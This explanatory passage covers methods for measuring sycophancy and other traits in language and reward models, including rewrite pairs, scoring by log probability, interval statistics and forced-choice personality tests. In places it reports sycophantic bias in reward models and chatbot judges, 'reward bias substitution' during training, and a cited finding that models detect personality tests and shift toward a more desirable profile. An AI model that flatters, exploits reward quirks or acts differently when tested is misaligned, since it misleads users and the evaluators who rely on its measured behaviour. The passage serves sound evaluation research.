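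Additivity fails when one feature's effect on the score depends on another feature. An exclamation mark, for example, might raise the score of a warm reply and lower the score of a formal one. Some replies also have no sensible version with the feature. When GPT-4o had to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, the final version asked whether the user wanted them "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues dropped datasets in which this happened often. They say their two assumptions are sufficient for the method to work, and they leave it to people who read the results to judge the quality of the rewrites.

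### Five features in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewrites to build pairs for a test of preference models, meaning models that score or rank replies. They studied five features:

- length, in the form of extra words that add little
- structure, such as lists in place of prose
- jargon
- sycophancy, which their instructions described as validating the user's perspective and mirroring the user's language
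- vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones.

Each feature had 100 questions. For length, structure and jargon, the researchers took real questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used 78 human-written questions about language-processing research and 22 generated ones. GPT-4o wrote a reply to each question, rewrote it to strengthen the feature, then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The two rewrites formed the pair.

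Three people judged each pair and could call it a tie. Crowd workers in the United States and Britain judged four of the features, and the researchers judged vagueness because the questions required specialist knowledge. Four open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the same pairs. Three chatbots (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also compared the replies.

The study reports skew, the share of pairs in which the model prefers the reply with the stronger feature, and miscalibration, the share in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's. Both are necessary because a high skew isn't always an error. The reward models preferred the more structured reply in 89.5% of pairs, but people usually did too, so miscalibration was only about 15%. The reward models preferred the longer reply in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in only 33.7%. They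 preferred the reply with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. Miscalibration exceeded 50% for both jargon and vagueness, and averaged 39.4% across all five features.

The length figures are compatible with Reber and colleagues' result. Even if a reward model scores longer replies only slightly higher, its scores can conflict with the preferences of people, who mostly dislike padding.

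The evaluators preferred the sycophantic reply in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. People chose it about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often than people did. A chatbot used to judge sycophancy is therefore likely to favour the sycophantic reply.

Some of the miscalibration may come from disagreement among the human judges. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, so it can't fall below 67%. The rate was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, which means all three judges agreed on only about one in six length pairs and fewer than one in four sycophancy pairs. Different judges could easily have reversed many of the two-to-one votes.

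The pairs also differ in features other than the intended one. In the researchers' example for length, the short reply lists three benefits of exercise. The long one adds a recommended daily duration and mentions cortisol, so it also contains new claims and more jargon. In their example for vagueness, the specific reply is in prose, while the vague one uses labelled headings. The same reward models strongly favoured structure, so the headings may explain part of their apparent preference for vagueness. The human judges said which reply they preferred, not which was vaguer or used more jargon, so their answers cannot show whether the rewrites changed only the intended feature.

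#### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

The researchers then tried to correct the reward models. They found training examples in which neither reply had a given feature, and had GPT-4o add the feature to the reply that people had rejected. They then trained the reward model to prefer the reply people had chosen to the altered one. They used between 500 and 1,000 such examples for each feature, and in some cases added 250 from ordinary conversations.

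Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. The results for individual features, in percentage points, were much less even:

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% confidence interval for miscalibration |
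|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |

Agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon, since the other three intervals include zero. The reward models already chose sycophantic replies less often than people did, so lowering that rate further could not bring them closer to the human choices.

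The new training pairs also matched an untouched reply with one that GPT-4o had rewritten. As in any pair where only one reply is rewritten, the reward model could learn to penalize GPT-4o's writing habits along with the jargon. Rewriting both replies would have reduced that risk.

Newer models have since replaced all seven preference models in the study, so its percentages describe systems from 2024 and 2025. The design is still useful, particularly the comparison with human choices on the same pairs.

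### Features that may not separate

A careful writer can avoid some off-target changes, but others occur because two features usually go together in models' writing. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) measured one such link in *Reward Bias Substitution*, using 14,375 replies from eight models to posts on the Reddit forum *Am I the Asshole* whose authors Reddit users had judged to be at fault. After the researchers controlled for the model and the post, replies that endorsed the poster were on average 124.5 characters shorter than replies that did not. They found no reliable link between the length of these open-ended replies and the verdicts the models gave when limited to one word.

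In a naturally written pair about agreement, the sycophantic reply tends to be shorter than the honest one, probably because disagreement calls for an explanation and agreement doesn't. In a pair about praise, the sycophantic reply tends to be longer, because compliments add words. If a tester combines both kinds in one sycophancy test, a model that simply prefers long replies will appear sycophantic on the praise pairs and honest on the agreement pairs.

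Equalising the lengths can introduce a new difference. Padding the agreement makes it wordy, while trimming the disagreement removes its reasons and may also remove expressions of doubt. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a reward that penalised length, running the training four times at each of three penalty levels, including zero. The average reply shortened from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the strongest, while the model's stated confidence in its trivia answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its accuracy on those questions fell from 56% to 41%, although accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed about the same.

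Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already tend to score lower. They did not measure hedging directly, and they tested only one chatbot and one reward model. The penalty had no significant effect on how often the chatbot abandoned an answer when the user objected, so changing length does not always change sycophancy. Even so, someone who shortens a reply to match its partner should check that the cut has not removed hedges such as "probably" and "I think".

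Warmth and agreement pose a similar problem, because Rehani and colleagues found a link between agreement and perceived empathy. A writer can disagree warmly, but readers may find the reply less warm than one that expresses the same sentiments and agrees.

When two features are hard to separate, the tester can write four versions instead of two: short and plain, short and warm, long and plain, long and warm. Suppose a reward model scores them 1.0, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.4. Warmth then adds 0.2 to a short reply and 0.8 to a long one, so no single number describes its effect, and the additivity that RATE requires does not hold. If the two effects were about equal, the tester could report one number with more confidence. If nobody can write all four versions naturally, the tester should report a preference for the combination.

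Linked features also make it hard to judge attempts to remove a bias. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" when suppressing one unwanted feature causes a model in training to exploit another. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of replies can reliably distinguish this from a real improvement. Their proof constructs four cases that have identical results on the fixed set and differ only in the language model at the start of training. Training produces a clean improvement in one of these cases but replaces one bias with another in a second. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested their retrained reward models on fixed pairs and on RewardBench, so we can't tell from their results whether a chatbot trained with those reward models would just write less jargon or would also pick up a different bad habit.

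### Checking the pairs before using them

Raters should first confirm that the target feature changed. The tester shows them both texts in random order and asks which is warmer, without revealing the intended answer, then asks separately which is more certain, more informative or better written. For a good pair, raters agree strongly on the first question and split evenly or mostly report ties on the others. Asking only which reply they prefer would mix all of these together. Including a few pairs with no intended difference also helps, because raters who confidently find one there are probably guessing what the tester wants. Matching the replies for how good they make the model look requires separate ratings.

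The tester should also measure the features that were supposed to stay the same. A script can count words, hedges, exclamation marks and list items, while a reader compares the facts and the recommendation. The tester has to make these comparisons within each pair. If the warm reply is 30 words longer in half the pairs and 30 words shorter in the rest, the average difference is zero, but every choice could still depend on length. Lamparth and colleagues found a related problem when they re-tested a published method for removing length bias. The average correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all replies, but rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, among replies to the same prompt.

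No list of features will be complete. Lamparth and colleagues describe an independent audit of the reward model they used, which found that it favoured replies with triple spaces between words and replies that included invented quotations from named officials. Few testers would think to count either, so someone still has to read a random sample of the pairs.

Finally, the tester should try to solve the set with a crude rule. The re-examination of BLiMP used rules such as "choose the sentence with this word in this position", and any success was a bad sign. Pairs about a trait differ visibly in the target feature, so a rule based on that feature, such as "choose the reply with 'brilliant' in it", should find the flattering reply. Success is a bad sign only when the rule uses only off-target features, such as "choose the longer reply" or "choose the reply with an exclamation mark".

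If the flattering reply is longer in 90 of 100 pairs, a model that always chooses the longer reply will score 90% for flattery. If the tester rewrites the set so that the flattering reply is longer in 50 pairs and shorter in the other 50, that model will score 50%. The tester can also report the two halves separately, since a model that favours flattery rather than length should choose the flattering reply in both. A more demanding check is to train a small classifier on length, punctuation and formatting, then test it on pairs it hasn't seen. If it identifies the flattering reply much more than half the time, the pairs need more rewriting. Without it, the same confound will affect anything computed from the pairs later, including a steering vector meant to represent flattery inside the model.

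## Scoring the choice

The same pair can have different winners under different readouts. Suppose a plain reply has 10 tokens and a log probability of −20, while a flattering reply to the same question has 14 tokens and a log probability of −25. The plain reply wins on total probability, since it is about 148 times (e⁵) as probable. But the flattering reply wins per token, with an average log probability of −1.79 against −2.00. A tester who used the total would report that the model avoids flattery, while one who used the per-token average would report that it favours flattery.

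### Five readouts

In the formulas below, x is the user's prompt, y is a reply and N is the number of tokens in the reply.

**Total log probability.** The tester adds up the log probabilities of the reply's tokens, with the prompt as context:

total(y) = log P(y | x) = Σ log P(token n | x, earlier tokens of y)

**Log probability per token.** This is the same sum divided by the length:

mean(y) = total(y) / N

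Many researchers convert a sentence's mean log-probability per token to perplexity, exp(−mean), for which lower is better. The conversion doesn't change how the sentences rank. *QFrBLiMP* (Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues, 2025) used perplexity to test 77 open models on 1,761 sentence pairs in Quebec French.

**Probability of an answer letter.** The tester shows the model both replies, labelled A and B, asks a question about them, and compares the probabilities of the two letters as the next token:

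choice(A) = P("A") / [P("A") + P("B")]

Scoring the choice by the probabilities of the answer letters needs counterbalancing, because models often favour one letter or position. It also needs a model that answers at once. If the model reasons first, the probabilities may vary with the reasoning it writes.

**Reward score.** The tester subtracts one reply's reward score from the other's:

margin = R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)

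The result describes the reward model's preference, and so what training with it would encourage. A chatbot may behave differently.

**Stated choice, sampled many times.** The tester asks the same question n times and counts how often the model names the first reply:

share = k / n

The share of times a model gives each answer depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. If a model has a 60% chance of answering "A" and a 40% chance of answering "B" at a temperature of 1, it will answer "A" about 69% of the time at a temperature of 0.5.

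| Readout | Access to token probabilities | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Total log probability | Needed for every token of the reply | Tends to favour short replies |
| Log probability per token | Needed for every token of the reply | Can favour predictable padding |
| Answer letter | Needed for the two letters | Letter and order bias |
| Reward score | Not needed, but the tester must be able to run the reward model | Says nothing direct about a chatbot |
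| Sampled choice | Not needed | Depends on the temperature and the wording of the question |

Access often settles the matter. Beauchemin and colleagues left out private models because they could not get the probabilities.

### Correcting for length

Each extra token multiplies the probability of a reply by a number no greater than 1, so a longer reply usually has a lower total log probability. Dividing that total by the number of tokens assumes that log probability falls in proportion to length. In the opening example, the flattering reply has four more tokens than the plain reply, and its log probability is 5 lower, a drop of 1.25 per extra token. The plain reply's average drop is 2.00 per token, so the extra tokens raise the average log probability. A stock phrase such as "I hope this helps" can therefore raise a reply's per-token score without making the model more likely to write that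 reply.

Dividing by length also undermines the subtraction argument behind minimal pairs. Suppose both replies begin with the same 20-token opening, which has a log probability of −2 and doesn't affect the probability of what follows. The totals become −22 and −27, and the gap is still 5. But per token, the plain reply now scores higher, at −22/30 = −0.73 against −27/34 = −0.79 for the flattering reply, so the shared opening has reversed the result. To avoid this, the tester can treat the opening as context and score only the part that differs. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) does this when scoring a grammatical construction given the words before it.

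A gentler correction, PenLP, divides by a dampened version of the length:

PenLP(y) = total(y) / ((5 + N) / (5 + 1))^α

*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) sets α to 0.8. With that value, the plain reply scores −9.61 and the flattering reply −9.94, so the plain reply again scores higher. As a check on their main analysis, the researchers also combined the total, the mean and PenLP in a single statistical model to predict which of two sentences people would choose.

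### Correcting for word frequency

Researchers often correct for word frequency and length together with the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR:

SLOR(y) = [total(y) − u(y)] / N

Here u(y) is the log probability the text would have if each token were drawn independently at its frequency in ordinary text. Hu and colleagues show that SLOR measures how much more likely the text's tokens are, on average, in context than in general.

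The correction can reverse a result. In the earlier example, "help" had a probability of 0.10 after "I will" and "assist" had 0.05. Suppose "help" makes up 0.05% of ordinary text and "assist" 0.01%. The context makes "help" 200 times likelier than usual and "assist" 500 times likelier, so "assist" gets the higher SLOR score.

SLOR assumes that frequency deserves full weight. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, replaced this assumption with two adjustable numbers, β and γ:

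score(y) = [total(y) − β·u(y) + γ] / N

Setting β to 1 and γ to 0 gives SLOR. For each of several models with up to 30 billion parameters, the researchers chose the values that best predicted people's ratings of 1,450 sentences. The fitted scores' correlation with the ratings was up to 0.17 higher than SLOR's. The fitted β was below 1 and the fitted γ was above 0, which means that SLOR overcorrects for both frequency and length. Larger models needed less correction for frequency because they were better at predicting rare words from context.

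No standard value will therefore suit every model. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) similarly reports that SLOR worked best for an older type of network and PenLP for a later group of models. "Help" scores higher than "assist" only if β is below about 0.43, so the conclusion depends on a number the tester doesn't know. Tjuatja and colleagues could estimate β because they had human ratings of how acceptable each sentence was. A test of formality has no equivalent ratings, and because formal words tend to be rarer, fully correcting for frequency might remove part of the trait.

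The safer approach is to write pairs whose replies match in length and word frequency. If both replies have the same number of tokens, the one with the higher total log-probability also has the higher mean. Where the lengths can't match, the tester should report results for both measures and state how many pairs have a different winner under each.

### Many ways to phrase one idea

Even when the options are matched for length and frequency, string probability can favour the wrong one. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water and must choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The whirlpool bath is the only sensible option, but a language model also gives probability to answers that aren't listed, and much of it goes to "bathtub". "Whirlpool bath" may then score lower than a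 less sensible option.

The same thing can happen with flattery. Suppose a model opens 60% of its replies with praise, split equally among twelve compliments, and the other 40% with a neutral phrase, split equally between two. Each compliment then has a probability of 5% and each neutral phrase 20%. Given a pair of one compliment and one neutral phrase, the model will favour the neutral phrase by four to one, although it usually flatters. Adding pairs with other compliments won't help, because each of those also has a probability of only 5%.

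Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing the probability of an answer after the question by its probability after a short generic prompt, such as "the answer is":

corrected(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | generic prompt)

For the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, from 61.0% to 66.7%. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a passage, it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%, whereas averaging per token raised accuracy to 77.2%.

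Dividing a reply's probability after the user's question by its probability after a generic prompt can cancel out the trait the tester wants to measure. If a model begins every reply with "Great question!", that phrase is equally likely after both prompts, so the ratio is 1 and the test shows no preference. The ratio measures how much the question raises the reply's probability, so it suits factual questions better than habits that appear everywhere.

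Holtzman and colleagues also removed the competition in one experiment by scoring the same sentence after each possible answer. A trait test can do something similar when the pair differs in the prompt. The tester scores one fixed reply, such as "Yes, that's right", once when the user has given an opinion and once when the user hasn't. The effects of length and word frequency cancel because the scored text is identical.

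### Whether asking and measuring agree

A tester who can't get a model's probabilities has to prompt it for judgements instead. Most of the evidence on whether the two methods agree comes from studies of grammar. Hu and Levy (2023) compared them directly in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. According to *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026), they found that prompted judgements diverged from token probabilities, more so as the question moved further from next-word prediction.

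Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, studied whether this gap depends on how capable the model is. They took the idea of task demands from developmental psychology, where a young child may fail a test because the question is confusing. They tested 13 open base models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, all trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

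Their first comparison was between free production and forced choice. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model has to find the price of the coat. The researchers either had the model write its own answer or compared the probabilities it gave to the correct answer, $1.50, and the tempting one, $3. The other problems were number puzzles. Their second comparison was between asking the model which of two BLiMP sentences was more grammatical, in both orders, and comparing the probabilities it gave to the sentences. They also compared these two methods on predicting the last word of a passage.

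Models generally did better with forced choice and with direct probabilities, and the advantage was smaller in larger models. This difference between small and large models was statistically significant for the number puzzles, grammar and word prediction, but not for trick questions like the one about the coat. On those, small models slightly favoured the correct answer over the tempting one but would mostly have written something else. Two of the five model families scored close to chance at every model size when asked about grammar. Hu and Frank tried only one wording for each question, and all their models are small by current standards.

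Later studies give reasons to doubt that the disagreement is only a matter of model size. Song and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether 21 open models could report on their own probabilities. If they could, a model's answers should predict its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model. The researchers found no such advantage. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) accepts that larger models answer questions about language better, but suggests that they may use different knowledge to answer than to generate text. If so, a model could answer accurately without reporting the preference that its probabilities show. The paper leaves open whether any introspection takes place.

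In *Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm*, Liu and Reiter (2026) put each sentence pair 50 times to five newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and compared the models' choices with those of 307 people. The pairs came from 150 contrasts in a linguistics journal, each with one original pair and seven variants. Removing two duplicate contrasts left 1,184 pairs.

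Most of the models Liu and Reiter tested chose the more acceptable sentence more often than people did. When they averaged the results by type of grammar, the correlation between models and people ranged from 0.63 to 0.92 across models and prompts. For individual items it was only 0.39 to 0.58, so models and people agreed less on single items than the averages suggest. Liu and Reiter did not measure string probabilities, so their study can't show whether asking a model to choose gives the same result as comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. Their sample prompts put the acceptable sentence first, and they do not report swapping the order. If they always used that order, a model that always chose the first sentence would have scored 100%.

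In a grammar test, a researcher can prefer the scoring method that produces more correct answers, but a trait test has no answer key. If a model assigns a flattering reply the higher probability but picks the plain one when asked which it prefers, both results may be valid. The probability is closer to what the model tends to write, while the stated choice is closer to how it would judge another model's reply. The tester should use the measure that matches the behaviour they want to make a claim about.

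### From choices to a score

The simplest summary is the share of pairs in which the text with the target feature wins:

share = (pairs won by the text with the feature) / (all pairs)

It treats a narrow win and a landslide alike. The mean margin keeps the size of each win:

mean margin = average of [S(text with the feature) − S(text without it)]

where S is any of the scores above. If S is total log probability, a margin of log 2 means that the text with the feature is twice as likely.

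The size of the margin is informative. Hu and colleagues found that, in English grammar pairs, a larger gap in log probability tended to go with a larger gap in people's ratings of the two sentences. The link weakened as the sentences in a pair differed more in meaning, so the margin may be less informative when comparing whole replies.

Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, measured how often eight Qwen2.5 models favoured the preferred reply, and by what mean margin, on 5,120 pairs of preferred and rejected replies from RewardBench. A 7-billion-parameter base model and a 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model favoured the preferred reply almost equally often, in 72.6% and 72.3% of pairs. But the smaller model's mean margin was larger, at 0.27 per token against 0.20.

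A few extreme pairs can dominate the mean margin. If nine pairs have a margin of +0.5 and the tenth, which contains a very rare word, has a margin of −10, the mean is −0.55 and the median is +0.5, even though the text with the feature won 90% of the pairs. Li recommends clipping extreme values, using averages that are less sensitive to them, or showing the whole distribution.

The Bradley–Terry model is useful when each reply has more than two versions, such as neutral, mildly flattering and gushing. It gives each version i a strength θ and assumes that

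P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

The difference between two versions' strengths is the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. Suppose the mild version beats the neutral one in 70% of comparisons, and the neutral version beats the gushing one in 80%. The odds are 7 to 3 and 4 to 1, so the odds of mild beating gushing should be 7/3 × 4 ≈ 9.3 to 1, a win rate of about 90%. If the tester observes only 60%, a single scale of strength doesn't describe the model's choices, perhaps because the gushing replies also differ in length.

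With only two versions, the Bradley-Terry model adds nothing to the share of comparisons each version wins, because it only converts that share into odds, such as 60% into 3 to 2. It also can't give a finite estimate when one version wins every comparison. Developers commonly train reward models with the same formula, in which a score difference of 1 corresponds to a predicted win rate of 73%.

### Which pairs the score describes

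Li argues that a score of this kind depends on the model, the scoring rule and the population of pairs. The Qwen models favoured the preferred reply more often in RewardBench's coding pairs than in its safety pairs, so a different mix of pairs would have changed the overall score.

A tester should report a flattery result with its scope, as in "In English replies to job applicants, where one reply opens with a compliment and the other with a neutral phrase of equal length, the model gave the complimentary reply a higher total log probability in 60% of pairs." If the tester cares only about those pairs, and the readout is the same every time, the 60% has no sampling error. Sampling error arises when the tester treats the pairs as a sample of all the pairs that could be written to the same specification.

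For 60 wins in 100 independent pairs, a standard method, the Wilson interval, gives

[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.60, n = 100 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.69. An exact calculation gives 0.497 to 0.697, which includes 0.50, so 60 out of 100 is borderline evidence of any preference. Li uses a more cautious bound and calculates that 185 pairs are enough for a margin of error of 10 percentage points, 738 for 5 points and 4,612 for 2 points. The usual approximation gives about 385 pairs for 5 points.

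#### Repeated draws and variants

Asking about each of 100 pairs 50 times produces 5,000 answers, but still only 100 pairs. Treating the answers as independent would shrink the interval around 60% to less than 1.5 points either side. The extra draws show how consistently the model answers each pair, and nothing about pairs the tester didn't write. If m is the number of draws per pair and ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same pair, the effective number of answers is roughly

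(total answers) / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 50 draws per pair and ρ = 0.8, the 5,000 answers give about as much precision as 124 independent ones. Writing 100 new pairs and asking each once would improve the estimate far more than another 5,000 draws on the old pairs.

Variants of one text cause the same problem. Suppose a tester writes 20 replies and makes five versions of each by changing names and details. If the model treats all five versions of a reply alike, 60 wins out of 100 amount to 12 out of 20, and the interval widens to 0.39–0.78. The eight pairs for each contrast in Liu and Reiter's data are related in the same way, so the 1,184 pairs represent 148 contrasts.

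The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, can account for this. The tester puts everything from one source text into one group, including its variants, both presentation orders and all repeated draws. A program then samples whole groups at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original data, and recomputes the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores forms the interval. When two models have faced the same pairs, the program should use the same sampled groups for both and record the difference between their scores.

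### When 50% is not the neutral point

A model with no tendency to flatter can score well below 50% if the flattering reply is always longer and replies are scored by total log probability. To find the neutral point, the tester can make control pairs by replacing each compliment with a neutral remark of the same length and similar word frequency, then comparing that reply with the plain one. If the model picks the longer reply in 30% of the control pairs and the flattering reply in 45% of the real ones, it probably leans towards flattery even though it scores below 50%.

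*Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* counts an item as correct only if a well-formed phrase scores higher than all four corrupted versions. The paper puts chance at 6.25%, which is one half to the fourth power. This figure assumes the four comparisons are independent, but they all involve the same well-formed phrase. If all five scores were random draws from the same distribution, the well-formed phrase would come first 20% of the time.

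Researchers can compare two models, or one model before and after training, on the same pairs without human answers. To claim that a model flatters too much, or more than people do, they also need people to judge those pairs, as in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*.

Scoring higher than people do isn't always better. In Liu and Reiter's study, people chose the more acceptable sentence about 93% of the time overall and about 80% of the time for sentences with omitted words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to 100% on many items. Llama 4 Maverick made more supposed errors, but its pattern of scores was closer to the human one.

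How much people disagree also depends on the material. Twelve annotators judged each of Beauchemin and colleagues' pairs, and the average share who sided with the majority ranged from 70% to 96%, depending on the type of grammar. The study used the majority's choice as its human baseline, so the baseline doesn't reflect that difference. For a trait, the tester should compare the model's share with the share of individual human choices that show the trait. If seven of ten people prefer the plain reply in every pair, the human baseline for flattery is 30%, but a majority vote would make it zero.

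## Pairing statements of equal social desirability

A model that has to choose between "I respect others" and "I cut others to pieces" will almost certainly choose the first, however it behaves in conversation. The tester wants the statements to differ in agreeableness, but they also differ in how good they make the model look. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had two language models rate the social desirability of such statements from 1 to 9. "Respect others" scored 9.00 and "Cut others to pieces" scored 1.00, the largest difference the scale allows.

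Softer wording narrows the gap in social desirability between opposite statements but doesn't close it. Among the 60 statements in the test, the opposites on agreeableness with the closest desirability ratings are "Am easy to satisfy" (6.63) and "Contradict others" (3.23). Extraversion statements are easier to match, with "Am the life of the party" at 6.47 and "Don't talk a lot" at 4.98.

Okada and colleagues attribute the tendency to training. Developers tune most models to be helpful and inoffensive, which rewards answers that people approve of. A model answering a questionnaire may adapt to what people in general admire, rather than to one user's beliefs as a sycophantic model does. Okada and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Salecha and colleagues, in which models detected that they were taking a personality test and shifted towards a more desirable profile.

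### Setting one trait against another

Psychologists reduce this bias by pairing equally desirable statements about different traits, so that neither choice makes the respondent look better. For example, "Treat all people equally" describes agreeableness and "Complete tasks successfully" describes conscientiousness, and both scored 9.00 for social desirability. Unflattering statements can be paired the same way, such as "Have a sharp tongue" (2.58) and "Retreat from others" (2.62).

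The two statements in each pair have different topics and share almost no words, so they are not strict minimal pairs, and comparing them controls for little besides desirability. The probability the model assigns to each statement would be a poor measure, because "Get chores done right away" and "Make friends easily" also differ in length and word frequency. Testers therefore ask the model which statement describes it better. Even then, choosing "Complete tasks successfully" over a statement about agreeableness could reflect high conscientiousness or low agreeableness.

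Pairing statements of equal social desirability gives some protection against flattering self-descriptions, but the tester no longer compares more of a trait with less of the same trait. This makes the choices much harder to turn into a score.

### Why counting choices fails

*Integration of the Forced-Choice Questionnaire and the Likert Scale* describes the simplest scoring method, which gives a trait one point each time the respondent picks its statement. Suppose a questionnaire covers warmth, diligence and curiosity with three pairs of statements, one for each combination of two traits, and two people take it, one high on all three traits and one low on all three.

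| | Warmth | Diligence | Curiosity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High respondent, true level out of 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 24 |
| Low respondent, true level out of 10 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| High respondent, score | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Low respondent, score | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Both respondents pick warmth over diligence, warmth over curiosity and diligence over curiosity, so their scores are identical. These scores are ipsative, meaning that everyone distributes the same three points, so nobody can score high or low on every trait.

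The fixed total also distorts how the traits appear to relate to each other. If every respondent has the same total, the variance of the total is zero. For k traits whose scores have equal variance v and average covariance c,

kv + k(k − 1)c = 0, so c/v = −1/(k − 1)

With three traits, the average correlation between scores is therefore −0.5, even if warm respondents also tend to be diligent and curious. With 30 traits it is only about −0.03, but few questionnaires measure that many.

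Ipsative scoring also distorts correlations with outside measures. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012), in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, explain that the covariances between ipsative scores and any outside measure must sum to zero. Even if warmth, diligence and curiosity all made a chatbot more popular, the scores for these traits couldn't all correlate positively with popularity if they were the only traits measured.

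### The Thurstonian model

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares argue that the scoring causes these problems and that the format is sound. Their alternative scoring method uses item response theory, a family of statistical models that infer a respondent's trait levels from individual answers. They introduced the method in an earlier paper, *Item response modeling of forced-choice questionnaires*, building on Louis Thurstone's 1927 theory of how people compare things.

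In this model, each statement has a latent utility, an unobserved value that reflects how well the statement seems to fit the respondent. The respondent chooses the statement with the higher utility. For statement i, which describes trait a, the utility is

tᵢ = μᵢ + λᵢηₐ + εᵢ

Here ηₐ is the respondent's level of the trait, λᵢ is how strongly the statement reflects it, and μᵢ is the statement's average utility across respondents. The last term, εᵢ, covers everything else and has variance ψᵢ². If statement k describes trait b, the probability of choosing i over k is

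P(i over k) = Φ[(μᵢ − μₖ + λᵢηₐ − λₖη_b) / √(ψᵢ² + ψₖ²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula resembles the Bradley–Terry model, except that a statement's strength depends on the respondent's traits. A program estimates the unknown quantities from the choices of many respondents.

The pairs determine whether the model can recover a respondent's overall level. Suppose a diligence statement and a warmth statement have equal average utilities, each with λ = 0.8 and ψ² = 0.36. A respondent one standard deviation above average on both traits chooses the diligence statement 50% of the time, and so does a respondent one standard deviation below average on both. The model therefore can't use this pair to distinguish them.

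If the warmth statement describes coldness instead, its λ becomes −0.8. The high respondent now chooses the diligence statement 97% of the time and the low respondent 3%. These choices distinguish a high overall level from a low one, but the diligence statement is also more attractive than the coldness statement, so a respondent who wants to look good will pick diligence whatever their actual level.

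Pairs whose statements reflect their traits with different strength give some information about trait level, though much less than the mixed pair does. With λ = 0.9 for diligence, λ = 0.4 for warmth and ψ² = 1 − λ² for each, the two respondents choose diligence 69% and 31% of the time.

Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (*Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, 2020) tested the Thurstonian model on simulated respondents whose true trait levels they knew. When every statement described the high end of its trait, the model's scores remained partly ipsative, even with 30 traits. The correlation between respondents' true and estimated averages across all traits never exceeded 0.85. The scores were usually more reliable than simple counts, but by at most 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale. With realistic statements and 30 traits, the estimate for an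 average respondent still had a margin of error of about ±0.9 standard deviations.

### Honest and fake-good answers from nine models

Okada and colleagues tested whether matched pairs reduce the bias in language models. They used the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits: agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness to experience. They started from 100 public statements and dropped two about voting. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then rated the desirability of each statement 30 times.

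An optimisation program chose 30 pairs from the remaining 98 statements. Each pair joined statements about two different traits, and each combination of traits appeared three times. The program first minimised the largest desirability gap within any pair, which came to 0.18 points on the nine-point scale. The average gap was 0.03.

The respondents were three models each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played the same 50 personas. For each persona, the researchers drew five trait scores, using correlations found in people, and turned them into a description with phrases such as "extremely" or "a bit". They could then check the test's results against the scores they had assigned.

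Each persona answered in two formats. In one, the model rated all 60 statements separately from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 7 ("very accurate"). In the other, it saw the 30 pairs and rated on a seven-point scale which statement described it better and by how much. The middle point meant "about the same", so the format didn't strictly force a choice. The researchers randomised which statement appeared on the left and scored the pairs with a graded version of the Thurstonian model.

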